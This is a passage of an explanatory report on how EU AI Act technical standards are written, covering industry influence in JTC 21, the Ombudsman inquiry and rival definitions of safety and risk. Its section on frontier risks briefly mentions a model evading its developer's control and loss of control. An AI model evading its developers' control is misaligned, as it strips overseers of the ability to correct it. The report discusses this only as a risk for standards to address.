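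The survey reached a larger share of the committee, but the Commission's interpretation of it combines groups with very different interests. Corporate Europe Observatory disclosed its categories and method. Together, the two sources suggest that people from companies and consultancies make up about half of the committee, and that civil society is a small minority.

### Where large companies have an advantage

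The Observatory's headcount shows that many committee members came from outside the largest technology firms. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, in fields as different as medical devices and telecoms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US companies, which is as many as came from civil society. Four more worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

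A multinational can join the national standards body in each European country where it has a branch, while a small firm can usually join only one. One anonymous expert recalled a meeting in which people from seven countries supported the same view, before it became clear that "they all have the same line manager". Consensus depends partly on how widely a view seems to be shared, so such repetition can mislead a working group. Dornier described similar cases, though neither account shows how often this happens.

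National committees control the votes, and some publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and branches of the Dutch company Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

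Staff from Microsoft also regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, not a personal or corporate one. But someone in that role usually has time to attend everything, and can influence a discussion by asking a question at the right moment or supporting a position half-heartedly.

Membership lists exaggerate how many people do the work. An officer of one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the standards in practice and at most five wrote them. Similarly, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, which gives the experts' affiliations, notes that some of them offered to contribute and then stopped responding. One well-prepared person who attends regularly may therefore have more influence than their share of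 the membership suggests, which could help a small safety group or a company equally.

### For and against a strong industry presence

Engineers at AI companies know how developers build systems, what they can measure and which failures occur in practice. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires this knowledge. It added that companies can reasonably take an active part because they are the main users of the standards. Because the standards are voluntary, developers may not use one they find unworkable. A safety requirement is more likely to work in a real product if engineers have helped to write it.

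Companies help write the rules that will bind them, and they have a commercial reason to keep those rules light. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards focused on best practice to enforceable requirements. Drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, companies respond by submitting their internal policies, which then shape the rest of the drafting. A safety group can use the call in the same way if it submits a complete text.

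An expert who worked in SC 42 and JTC 21 described a strong push from large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management duty. The Commission found this international standard unsuitable for the Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The committee eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where European law required. According to the Observatory, the disagreement delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

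European experts and the Commission resisted a text that did not fit the law, so the companies did not get their way. Most of the evidence for corporate pressure comes from interviews with about a dozen people, some anonymous and several critical of industry. But the objection to the text does not depend on those interviews, because the Commission reached its own conclusion about it.

A company's engineer may know best how to test a system but still be a poor judge of how much harm the public should accept. This is a reason to involve companies in writing tests, and to make sure people without a commercial interest are present when a committee decides what counts as a pass.

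### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of its working group on operational aspects. The Commission answered in August that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas or minutes directly. By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to do four things:

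- publish the affiliation of each expert
- ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- make minutes and working documents public
- improve the balance between industry and other interests

It suggested modelling the rules on those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies.

European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions. She objected in particular to the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. She found this hard to reconcile with EU Court of Justice rulings that require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

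#### The Commission's reasons

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring but maintained that it could not interfere in technical content. It pointed out that seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part.

The Commission rejected the expert-group rules partly because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 applied that rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. The Commission added that someone would first have to assess how disclosing membership or documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards. It also regarded the internal rules of private organisations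 as a matter for those organisations.

The Commission said it would have to refuse to release drafts and minutes, to protect commercial interests. It argued that the Court's ruling on free access to harmonised standards did not cover these documents, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. In its response to the Observatory a year earlier, the Commission had also given data protection as a reason, and noted that anyone could see the documents by joining through a national body.

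The point about conflicts of interest is a good reason to admit companies, but it does not justify concealing which ones take part, since a committee can publish affiliations and still admit everyone. The commercial argument has some force for drafts, which compete with the standards that these bodies sell, but not for lists of participants, because people do not buy standards to get those lists. Data protection is a more serious concern for individuals, which JTC 21 could address by publishing the names of organisations, or reliable totals for each type of employer. Some national committees already disclose their members, so some disclosure is practical.

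#### The decision

European Ombudsman Anjinho welcomed the detailed reply in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, but found that important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the Court had not ruled on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

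Anjinho issued her decision on 25 November. She found no maladministration, according to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that it reviewed their standards meaningfully before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

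The Commission can cite the decision to say that it did its job, and the Observatory can point out that the Ombudsman still saw a need for more openness. The decision's direct effect is limited, because the Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission and her mandate does not cover private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. Whether the public has a right to see the minutes remains unsettled until a court decides.

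### Where AI safety organisations fit in

Besides the four Annex III organisations, the Commission named 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as civil society organisations active in developing the AI Act standards. 5Rights campaigns for children's rights online, Equinet is a network of national equality bodies, and Algorithm Audit examines algorithms for bias. All three deal with harms AI systems can already cause, especially discrimination and harm to children, and none works mainly on severe risks from frontier models.

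The Commission offered these names as examples, so specialists in severe risks may also be taking part. Neither JTC 21's platform nor Corporate Europe Observatory's figures can show how many do. A researcher from an AI safety organisation who joined through the French standards body would appear on the platform only as a French appointee. The Observatory would probably count the same person under think tanks or civil society, which its published figures do not divide by subject.

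Some of them may also stay away because JTC 21's AI Act standards do not cover general-purpose models. An organisation worried about loss of control over a frontier model may prefer to work on the EU's code of practice or respond to NIST's consultations. Its expertise could still be useful to JTC 21, for instance in the drafts on robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. An organisation that does join can announce its membership, as many participants already do on LinkedIn, so that others with similar concerns know whom to contact.

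## Which idea of safety to argue from

Members of a standards committee use the word "safety" in different ways. An engineer may be thinking of injuries, a compliance manager of fines, and an equality body of discrimination. A safety framing is an account of what safety is, which harms count, and whom a standard should protect. A committee that works from one framing may reject a proposal argued from another as irrelevant, even if its members share the concern behind it.

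Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job and uses a vendor's software to rank them. The recruiter sees the 50 with the highest scores and rarely opens the rest. The software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment, so many women who took time off to raise children are not among the 50. The software has not malfunctioned, and the employer is pleased with the shortlist. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists biased decisions alongside system failures as ways high-risk AI can ruin lives.

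### The framings compared

| Framing | What risk means | Whose loss counts | Typical requirement | Who tends to favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and functional safety (ISO/IEC Guide 51, IEC 61508) | The probability of harm combined with its severity | People who could get hurt, and owners of property | Identify hazards, reduce the risk and test the result | Safety engineers and product regulators | Unfair treatment without injury does not count |
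| Organisational risk management (ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 42001) | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | Mainly the organisation | Policies, named responsibilities, audits and reviews | Large companies and certifiers | The organisation chooses its own objectives |
| Trustworthiness (SC 42) | No separate definition; in practice, a shortfall in a quality such as robustness | Any stakeholder, including the customer | Measure and report each quality | AI engineers and researchers | It does not rank qualities that conflict |
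| Fundamental rights (the EU request) | Possible interference with a person's rights | The people affected, especially vulnerable groups | Assess the impact and consult those affected | Civil society, equality bodies and lawyers | A test cannot settle whether an interference is justified |
| Safety of the whole system | Loss through poor control of people and machines working together | Anyone whose loss the analysts set out to prevent | Analyse and test the whole process | System-safety engineers | Two teams may analyse the same process differently |

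### Product and functional safety

ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises committees on how to deal with safety in any standard. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe product can therefore still carry some risk, and someone must decide how much is tolerable. Under the guide, designers should first try to remove a hazard, then guard against it, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains.

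Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a machine when a hand comes too close. IEC 61508, the basic standard in this field, sets four levels of reliability for such functions. If a function rarely has to act, the chance of a dangerous failure when it is needed must be below one in ten at the lowest level and below one in 10,000 at the highest.

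AI is hard to fit into this scheme. Engineers can trace each requirement of an ordinary program to the code that carries it out, but a trained model's behaviour comes largely from its data. SC 42's technical report on functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check the first with existing functional safety standards and the second with additional methods, but they know of no adequate methods for the third. One common solution is to have a simple conventional system monitor the AI component and take over if the component goes outside safe limits.

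A committee that applied Guide 51 unchanged to the hiring tool would find little to require, because a rejected applicant loses income and perhaps a career but isn't injured. An advocate could argue that long unemployment damages health, but that damage would be hard to trace to one ranking. The same framing works much better for AI that decides which hospital patients to treat first. If the software places someone with a heart attack low in the queue, the harm is physical, and a committee can set a maximum rate of missed emergencies.

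This framing can give an auditor a clear pass or fail, but it depends on estimating the probability of harm, which is hard when the harm has never happened. The difficulty is greatest for severe risks from frontier models.

### Organisational risk management

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so an unexpected rise in sales counts as a risk, just as a lawsuit does. This definition suits a board that has to weigh very different matters against each other. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, takes the same approach. The organisation sets its objectives for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, selects controls and audits itself.

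The standard also requires the organisation to assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society, but the organisation sets its own criteria for deciding what to do about the results.

Under this framing, the hiring tool's vendor would make someone responsible for addressing bias, carry out an impact assessment and record the risk of discrimination claims. The assessment might well reveal the problem with career gaps. But rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so the vendor could conclude that a claim was unlikely and make only minor changes. An auditor who checked the procedures could find them all in order.

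Organisational requirements can still achieve things that a product test can't, such as giving a named executive the power to stop a release or letting staff report a danger without going through their manager. A management standard is the natural place for an advocate to seek such requirements. The companies that pressed for ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe also had a practical argument, since one management system for every market costs less than several.

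### Trustworthiness

SC 42's terminology standard defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Safety is only one of the qualities it covers; others include reliability, security, privacy and transparency. Most of the resulting work develops ways to measure or describe one quality at a time. In February 2026, for instance, ETUC reported a ballot on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

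The idea of trustworthiness has also shaped European work. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the Commission treated trustworthiness as a theme running through all the standards it requested, and did not request a separate standard on it. JTC 21 continued its trustworthiness work anyway, and also took up AI-enhanced nudging and the competence of AI ethicists, neither of which the Commission had requested. A committee that frames its work around trustworthiness may therefore be more willing than others to add a new concern.

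For the hiring tool, the vendor might have to report how accurate the scores are and whether changing a CV's layout alters them. The committee's choice of accuracy measure matters a lot. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 applicants have no career gap, and the tool judges 95% of them correctly but only 60% of the 100 with a gap. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which hides its poor performance on applicants with career gaps unless the vendor must also report accuracy for each group.

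The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, might help less than its title suggests. According to ETUC, it covers bias that the provider or the employer using the tool did not intend, as judged by their specifications. If the employer had specified that unbroken employment should count in an applicant's favour, the draft might not cover the resulting disadvantage to women, although a court could still find indirect discrimination.

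The employer is a stakeholder too, and may expect a fast shortlist more than a fair one. SC 42's definition does not settle whose expectations should come first.

### Fundamental rights

The rights in question are mostly those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination, privacy, fair working conditions and the right to an effective remedy. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warns that AI can profoundly affect people's rights when authorities use it to decide who receives benefits or asylum. An AI system can infringe these rights even when it works exactly as its designers intended.

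Lawyers usually ask whether an interference with a right has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, rather than accepting it because it is unlikely. The vendor of the hiring tool would therefore have to examine whether the job requires unbroken employment. It might also have to consult applicants or groups representing them, and give rejected applicants enough information to challenge the result.

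A tool can treat people equally and still perform badly. A hiring tool that ranked applicants at random would give men and women the same chances, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. A standard with a rights requirement therefore also needs a performance requirement.

The range of rights also means that a committee has to choose which harms a standard covers. In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, a note on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, Veale asks whether a standard would list the risks to be examined or leave the provider to decide which ones to look for. He distinguishes allocative harms, such as losing a job or a loan, from representational harms, such as stereotyping. A standard limited to allocative harms would cover a tool that kept applicants from getting an interview, but not one that described applicants from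 one region as poor communicators and still shortlisted them.

### Safety of the whole system

System-safety engineering developed largely in aerospace and defence. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the danger comes from how software, people and organisations interact. She treats safety as a problem of control. Roel Dobbe applied this approach to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

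An analysis of this kind has four main steps:

1. Name the losses that the system must not cause.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the process, and what feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each control action could cause a loss, for example by coming too late or not at all.
4. Look for the causes and change the process to prevent them.

Applying the analysis to the hiring tool would soon reveal a problem with feedback. The employer learns how its hires turned out but nothing about the people it rejected, so if the tool keeps excluding excellent applicants, the employer's records will never show the mistake. Testing the scoring model on its own would not reveal this. A standard could require the employer to have someone regularly review a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing their scores, and to name a person who can suspend the tool.

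Veale raises a similar concern about organisations, where AI can encourage a "target culture" in which people change their work to suit the system. A committee could easily leave this out of scope. He also contrasts laboratory tests with trials in real use. NIST made a comparable choice about scope when it excluded whole AI systems from its draft on documentation.

Defenders of component tests can reply that the vendor controls the scoring model but not how the employer uses it. Component tests are also easier to repeat, while two teams of analysts may map the same hiring process differently. Someone has to test the model in any case, and an analysis of the whole process without measurements would be hard to audit, so the practical question is whether a standard should require more than component tests.

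This framing would fit several SC 42 projects. ETUC lists a framework for human-machine teams, a collection of examples, guidance on human oversight and a proposed standard on how organisations should put such teams into practice.

### Why the Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirement because the standard and the Act had "foundational differences" in how they understood risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

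In the case of the hiring tool, ISO/IEC 42001 helps the vendor manage uncertainty about its own objectives, which may include fairness if the vendor chooses. The Act requires the vendor to protect applicants' health, safety and rights whatever its objectives are. A company could therefore run an excellent management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and still fail to meet the Act's requirements.

The Commission therefore objected to the standard's definition of risk and its purpose, which a few added clauses on discrimination would not have changed. Those who wanted a separate European standard could argue from what the law meant, while supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 had to argue mainly from convenience and international consistency. The legal argument prevailed because the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that did not fit the Act, but the same argument might well have lost in a committee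 without a legal mandate.

A company in Europe can still use ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management in general and add EN 18286 for its legal duties. Until 12 February 2026, CEN and CENELEC circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, but ETUC notes that they do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

### How the European drafts define risk

JTC 21 did not choose between product safety and rights. It kept the definition of risk from the first and added the second to the definition of harm. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for EN 18286, reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, which the committee later revised. In that draft:

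- **Risk** combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability takes account of whether people can avoid or limit the harm.
- **Harm** includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury and damage to health, property or the environment. It may be psychological, societal or economic.
- **Severity** need not be a number. For rights, it depends on matters such as how many people are at risk, whether anyone can put the harm right, and whether children are among those affected.
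- **Quality** means meeting regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which includes customers' expectations.

Under these definitions, the women whom the hiring tool marks down count as harmed. Their risk is greater because they may not know the tool exists and so cannot easily protect themselves. The employer's satisfaction no longer counts as evidence of quality. The draft also covers risks to the management system and risks from the product in separate clauses, which makes it harder for a company to treat a threat to its business as a threat to the public.

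The companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, makes the same distinction more firmly. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version that went to public enquiry in May, is based on "product-safety-focused risk management" and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to its scope, it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000 appears only in an informative annex, which contains no requirements.

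Under the draft, the provider sets criteria for acceptable risk and identifies hazards in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, tests the system and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider keeps monitoring the system after it reaches the market and collects the evidence in a risk management file. The definition of that file comes from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

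Two definitions in the draft affect what a safety advocate can argue. Foreseeable misuse may be intentional, so an advocate can use that definition to raise concerns about deliberate abuse. The definition of "state of the art", which the provider has to take into account, is less helpful. It means generally accepted good practice and does not necessarily include experimental research, so an advocate with a new test for dangerous behaviour would first need to show that other people already use it successfully.

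The third detail is the scope. In February, ETUC described the draft as covering risks to organisations, markets and society at large, and noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope published in May names only health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure can count if it may affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone concerned about AI's effect on public debate would therefore do better to argue from freedom of expression and information than from harm to society.

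#### Who decides what is acceptable

CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. Suppose the hiring tool's vendor decides that women's chance of reaching the shortlist must be at least four-fifths of men's, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, while a competitor chooses two-thirds. Both criteria are measurable, and the draft's scope gives no basis for deciding which is right.

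Recording the choice is still better than leaving it unrecorded, because an authority can ask for the criterion and the evidence behind it. The draft also has an informative annex on fundamental rights, part of which covers setting criteria for interferences with those rights. But the company that sells the tool makes the first decision about how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

### Whether rights belong in standards at all

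Before the AI Act, according to Gornet and Maxwell, the EU had never used harmonised standards to show that a product respected fundamental rights. The regulation that governs European standardisation mentions health, safety and the environment, but not rights. Critics think the AI Act goes too far in extending a method designed for products to rights, while defenders answer that leaving rights out would be worse.

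#### Only a court can decide

Gornet and Maxwell argue that nobody can certify compliance with fundamental rights through a technical standard, because whether a violation has occurred depends heavily on context and a judge has to decide it. For example, a hiring tool that marks applicants down for a career gap might be justified for a job that needs recent practice but unlawful for most others, and the vendor may not know which jobs its customers will use the tool for. They do think standards can help spread good practice.

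Ho-Dac (2023) argues in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* that the same difficulty is a reason to write standards. Companies need some predictability before a case reaches court, and a standard can give them methods for identifying the rights at stake and reducing the risk to those rights. Courts can still apply the law afterwards. Ho-Dac is a law professor and a volunteer expert on the French AI standards committee.

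Her reply works well for methods, but the presumption of conformity complicates it. A vendor that follows every step of a cited standard gains the presumption even if its tool discriminates. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so rejected applicants can still sue under equality law if they find out what happened.

#### Value judgements belong to politics

The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a "twin track" proposal from Karen Yeung, a professor at the university, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy. Standards bodies would continue to write standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. The Commission would issue common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself, for subjects that cause serious political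 disagreement or on which the interests of affected people conflict with those of the provider.

Yeung and Shaw accept that standards bodies do the first kind of work well. They object to the second kind because the process lacks public scrutiny and lets well-resourced companies weaken protections in their own interest. The University of Birmingham describes such rules as "socio-technical".

Ho-Dac proposes a different division, in which standards supply methods and the law still decides how much interference with a right is acceptable. This answers much of the objection in principle, but prEN 18228 leaves the acceptable level to the provider, which neither Ho-Dac nor Yeung and Shaw proposed.

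The twin track has difficulties too. A single standard for hiring tools would contain both an accuracy test and a decision about how much error to tolerate, so it's not obvious which track it belongs in. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria. The Commission is also more accountable than a private committee, but it is an executive body, not an elected legislature. In its February 2026 reply, it said it had no plans for common specifications under the AI Act but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

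#### Technical wording hides political choices

Veale gives the example of a system that has to warn its user when it is unsure of a result, and asks whether 80% confidence is low enough to justify a red warning. A committee that picks the threshold makes a value judgement, but leaving it to each provider would hardly set a standard.

Defenders can propose a procedure between the two, in which the committee would require the provider to state its choice, give reasons and discuss it with the people affected. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 goes some way towards this. Under a note on risks to rights, checks can include consultation with affected people or civil society groups, review by independent experts, contact with bodies that enforce rights, and tests in real-world conditions. But these checks are optional, and the draft's annex on consultation is only informative. A single comment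 asking JTC 21 to require consultation would help this position more than another general statement about the importance of rights.

Consultation also has limits, because the vendor chooses whom to invite and applicants may disagree with one another. But consultation produces a record of objections that an auditor can compare with what the vendor did next.

#### Standards bodies lack the legitimacy and the expertise

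Ho-Dac largely accepts the criticism that standards bodies lack legitimacy. They are private, industry dominates them, and they do not debate in public as a parliament does. She argues that these faults call for reform but do not justify ignoring rights. A 2022 reform gave national bodies the exclusive right to vote on harmonised standards, which ended direct votes by companies. She also suspects that some private organisations say they lack the competence to deal with rights because they do not want to deal with them.

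That suspicion is hard to prove, but her main point doesn't depend on it. If JTC 21 removed rights from its drafts, the same companies would still write the remaining clauses, and providers would have less guidance on discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute identified a deeper problem in 2023, which was that legislators expected standards to clarify the Act's requirements, yet neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions. Bringing more rights experts into JTC 21 would improve the drafts but would not give the committee the authority to settle those questions.

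#### The methods are immature

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the management of risks to rights as immature compared with that of health and safety risks. Product engineers can draw on decades of accident records and test results, but few comparable records exist of people an algorithm wrongly rejected. Veale warns that a standard written before good methods exist may be weak and could keep practice weak afterwards.

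People who want to go ahead can point to recent work. ETUC reports that FRA based its study of high-risk AI on interviews with providers, users and experts in fields that included employment. In December 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to assessing effects on fundamental rights. Its steps include structured discussions with the people concerned or their representatives about how severe and likely the effects are. Data protection also offers a precedent in EN 17529, a European standard cited by Ho-Dac on building privacy into products. It was not expected to give a presumption of conformity, though, so it is a better precedent for guidance than for a harmonised standard.

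A committee can allow for immature methods by requiring providers to assess and record effects on rights now, and adding specific measurements as evidence builds up. For some years, providers would gain the presumption of conformity by meeting fairly modest requirements, which is a real drawback.

### Choosing a framing for the committee

An advocate can choose a framing of safety based on which arguments the committee can act on, without having to believe that the framing is correct.

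| Framing | Before an engineering committee | Before a management-systems committee | Before a legally mandated committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and functional safety | Members know the vocabulary and can test the result | A measured hazard gives managers a clear reason to act | The AI Act uses the same two-part definition of risk |
| Organisational risk management | It can ensure that someone acts on a failed test | It matches the structure of the committee's standards | It suits duties that concern the organisation, such as keeping procedures |
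| Trustworthiness | Many of its qualities are measurable | It offers ready headings for objectives and controls | The Act also requires several of its qualities, such as accuracy and robustness |
| Fundamental rights | It can reveal groups that an average score conceals | Impact assessments already cover people outside the organisation | The Act names rights as something to protect |
| Safety of the whole system | It explains failures that component tests miss | Management standards already deal with people and feedback | The duty of human oversight covers over-reliance on a system's output |

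In an engineering committee, someone worried about the hiring tool might propose that vendors report error rates separately for applicants with and without career gaps. This would give members something to measure, which a general appeal to dignity, even a sound one, probably would not.

A management-systems committee would find a requirement about people and decisions more useful. The advocate could ask for a named person with the power to suspend the tool, and for a review whenever the tool's error rates for two groups differ by more than a stated amount. Most members will be used to auditing these responsibilities. Arguments about the whole system are also easier to make here than in a committee that deals only with models.

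In a committee working under a legal mandate, the proposal should start from the relevant article of the law. For the hiring tool, it could start from the duty to manage risks to fundamental rights and then set out a method for finding groups at a disadvantage. The checklist that the European Commission uses to review harmonised standards discourages committees from interpreting the law, so a clause defining unlawful discrimination would risk rejection. The checklist also favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources. Demands for better-trained staff therefore fit more easily into the quality management standard, which the Act directs at the organisation.

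Translating a concern into a measurement can also narrow it. Error rates show that the tool treats people with career gaps differently, but not whether an employer should count career gaps at all. An advocate who gets the measurement into the standard may still need to raise that question with legislators, an equality body or a court.

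## Whether severe risks from frontier models belong in formal standards yet

Many AI safety researchers worry most that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that its developer could lose control of it, which are risks that an AI hiring tool does not pose. Their proposals rest on the view that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strict precautions.

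California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert help with a weapon or evade its developer's control.

Under a proposal based on this framing, the developer usually tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release and adds protections if the results cross a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced such policies, called frontier AI safety frameworks, by November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, notes that these frameworks typically focus on a narrow subset of risks. A committee that used only this framing would have no reason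 to examine the hiring tool.

### Why the framing suits committees poorly

Two laboratories using the cylinder in the toy standard get the same result. Suppose a draft standard instead limits a model to a score of 60% on a set of questions about dangerous biology. One laboratory asks each question once and records 48%. Another gives the same model a search tool and five attempts at each question, and records 71%. The model passes in one laboratory and fails in the other, although both followed the text.

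Current tests are still unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe model evaluation as an immature science in which changing the prompt can significantly alter the result. They quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, largely agrees, and its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature".

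Test scores are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work.

Standards committees usually write for many producers, who want their products to work together or to sell in several countries. Only about a dozen companies have frontier safety frameworks, and their models can work without a common standard. If those companies supply most of the experts, consensus depends heavily on the people the standard would constrain.

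No one has a record of AI catastrophes to study. Speakers at a July 2026 conference, described in ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), discussed using capability thresholds and threat modelling in place of the missing data. Threat modelling means working out, step by step, how someone could cause a particular harm. It can show which capabilities matter, but experts still have to judge how likely an attack is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use.

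### The case for engaging early

Some researchers treat these difficulties as a reason to start sooner. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that international standards could spread safe practice among rival companies and countries. He urged AI researchers and leading laboratories to take part early. Existing standards projects dealt mainly with market efficiency and ethical concerns, and Cihon doubted that these would be enough to create "a culture of responsible deployment" (quoted in Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*).

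In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made standards a foundation of their plan for regulating frontier models. They wanted developers to assess dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, follow standard deployment protocols and monitor for new information after deployment. Several of these ideas have since entered company policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed evaluation before and after deployment and external oversight among their shared features.

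In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026), ANSI invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join INCITS 594, a formal US standards project to write a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. The announcement mentions advanced cybersecurity and biological threats. INCITS could later propose the result to SC 42 as an international standard.

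SC 42 has worked on more ordinary risks. In October 2024, ISO/IEC (2024) opened a ballot on guidance for addressing risks in generative AI systems, covering the sources of risk, the people who face them and possible controls. A new work item proposal to ISO on generative AI lists several concerns, including copyright infringement, prompt-based attacks and the lack of any standard defining the responsibilities of the different parties. Clear responsibilities would help with severe risks too, but neither text is specifically about catastrophe.

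In China, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, while TC260's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, deals mostly with training data, unlawful or discriminatory content and the security of the service. A rating scheme in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reserves its top grade for countries whose arrangements include certification or testing and regular updates, as well as naming the risks.

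California's SB 53 gives early standards a legal use by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not make them follow any particular standard, but a company's published framework would show if it ignored a well-known one.

These events give Cihon's advice some support. INCITS 594 started seven years after his report, and someone who had joined a committee in 2019 to work on catastrophic risks would have spent much of that time on terminology and management systems. But they would have known the procedure and the other members when a relevant project began.

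### Whether government institutes should lead

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Fort argues that they are well placed to contribute to standards because they combine technical staff with public authority. They also do not depend on selling standards, so they could make their work free to read.

Fort considers three groups of countries that might work together. One is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration at an AI summit in 2024. The ratings in the table are Fort's judgements.

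| Who would cooperate | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US and Chinese institutes, perhaps with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work internally |

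A small group of like-minded countries could agree quickly, but China and others might reject the result. SC 42 has broader membership, but Fort thinks most of its national bodies lack deep expertise in AI. Institutes could supply that expertise by advising those bodies or nominating experts.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that standards were a core function of the early British, US and Japanese institutes, none of which had regulatory powers. Critics complained that the institutes might duplicate the work of standards bodies, and that close relations with industry could affect their impartiality.

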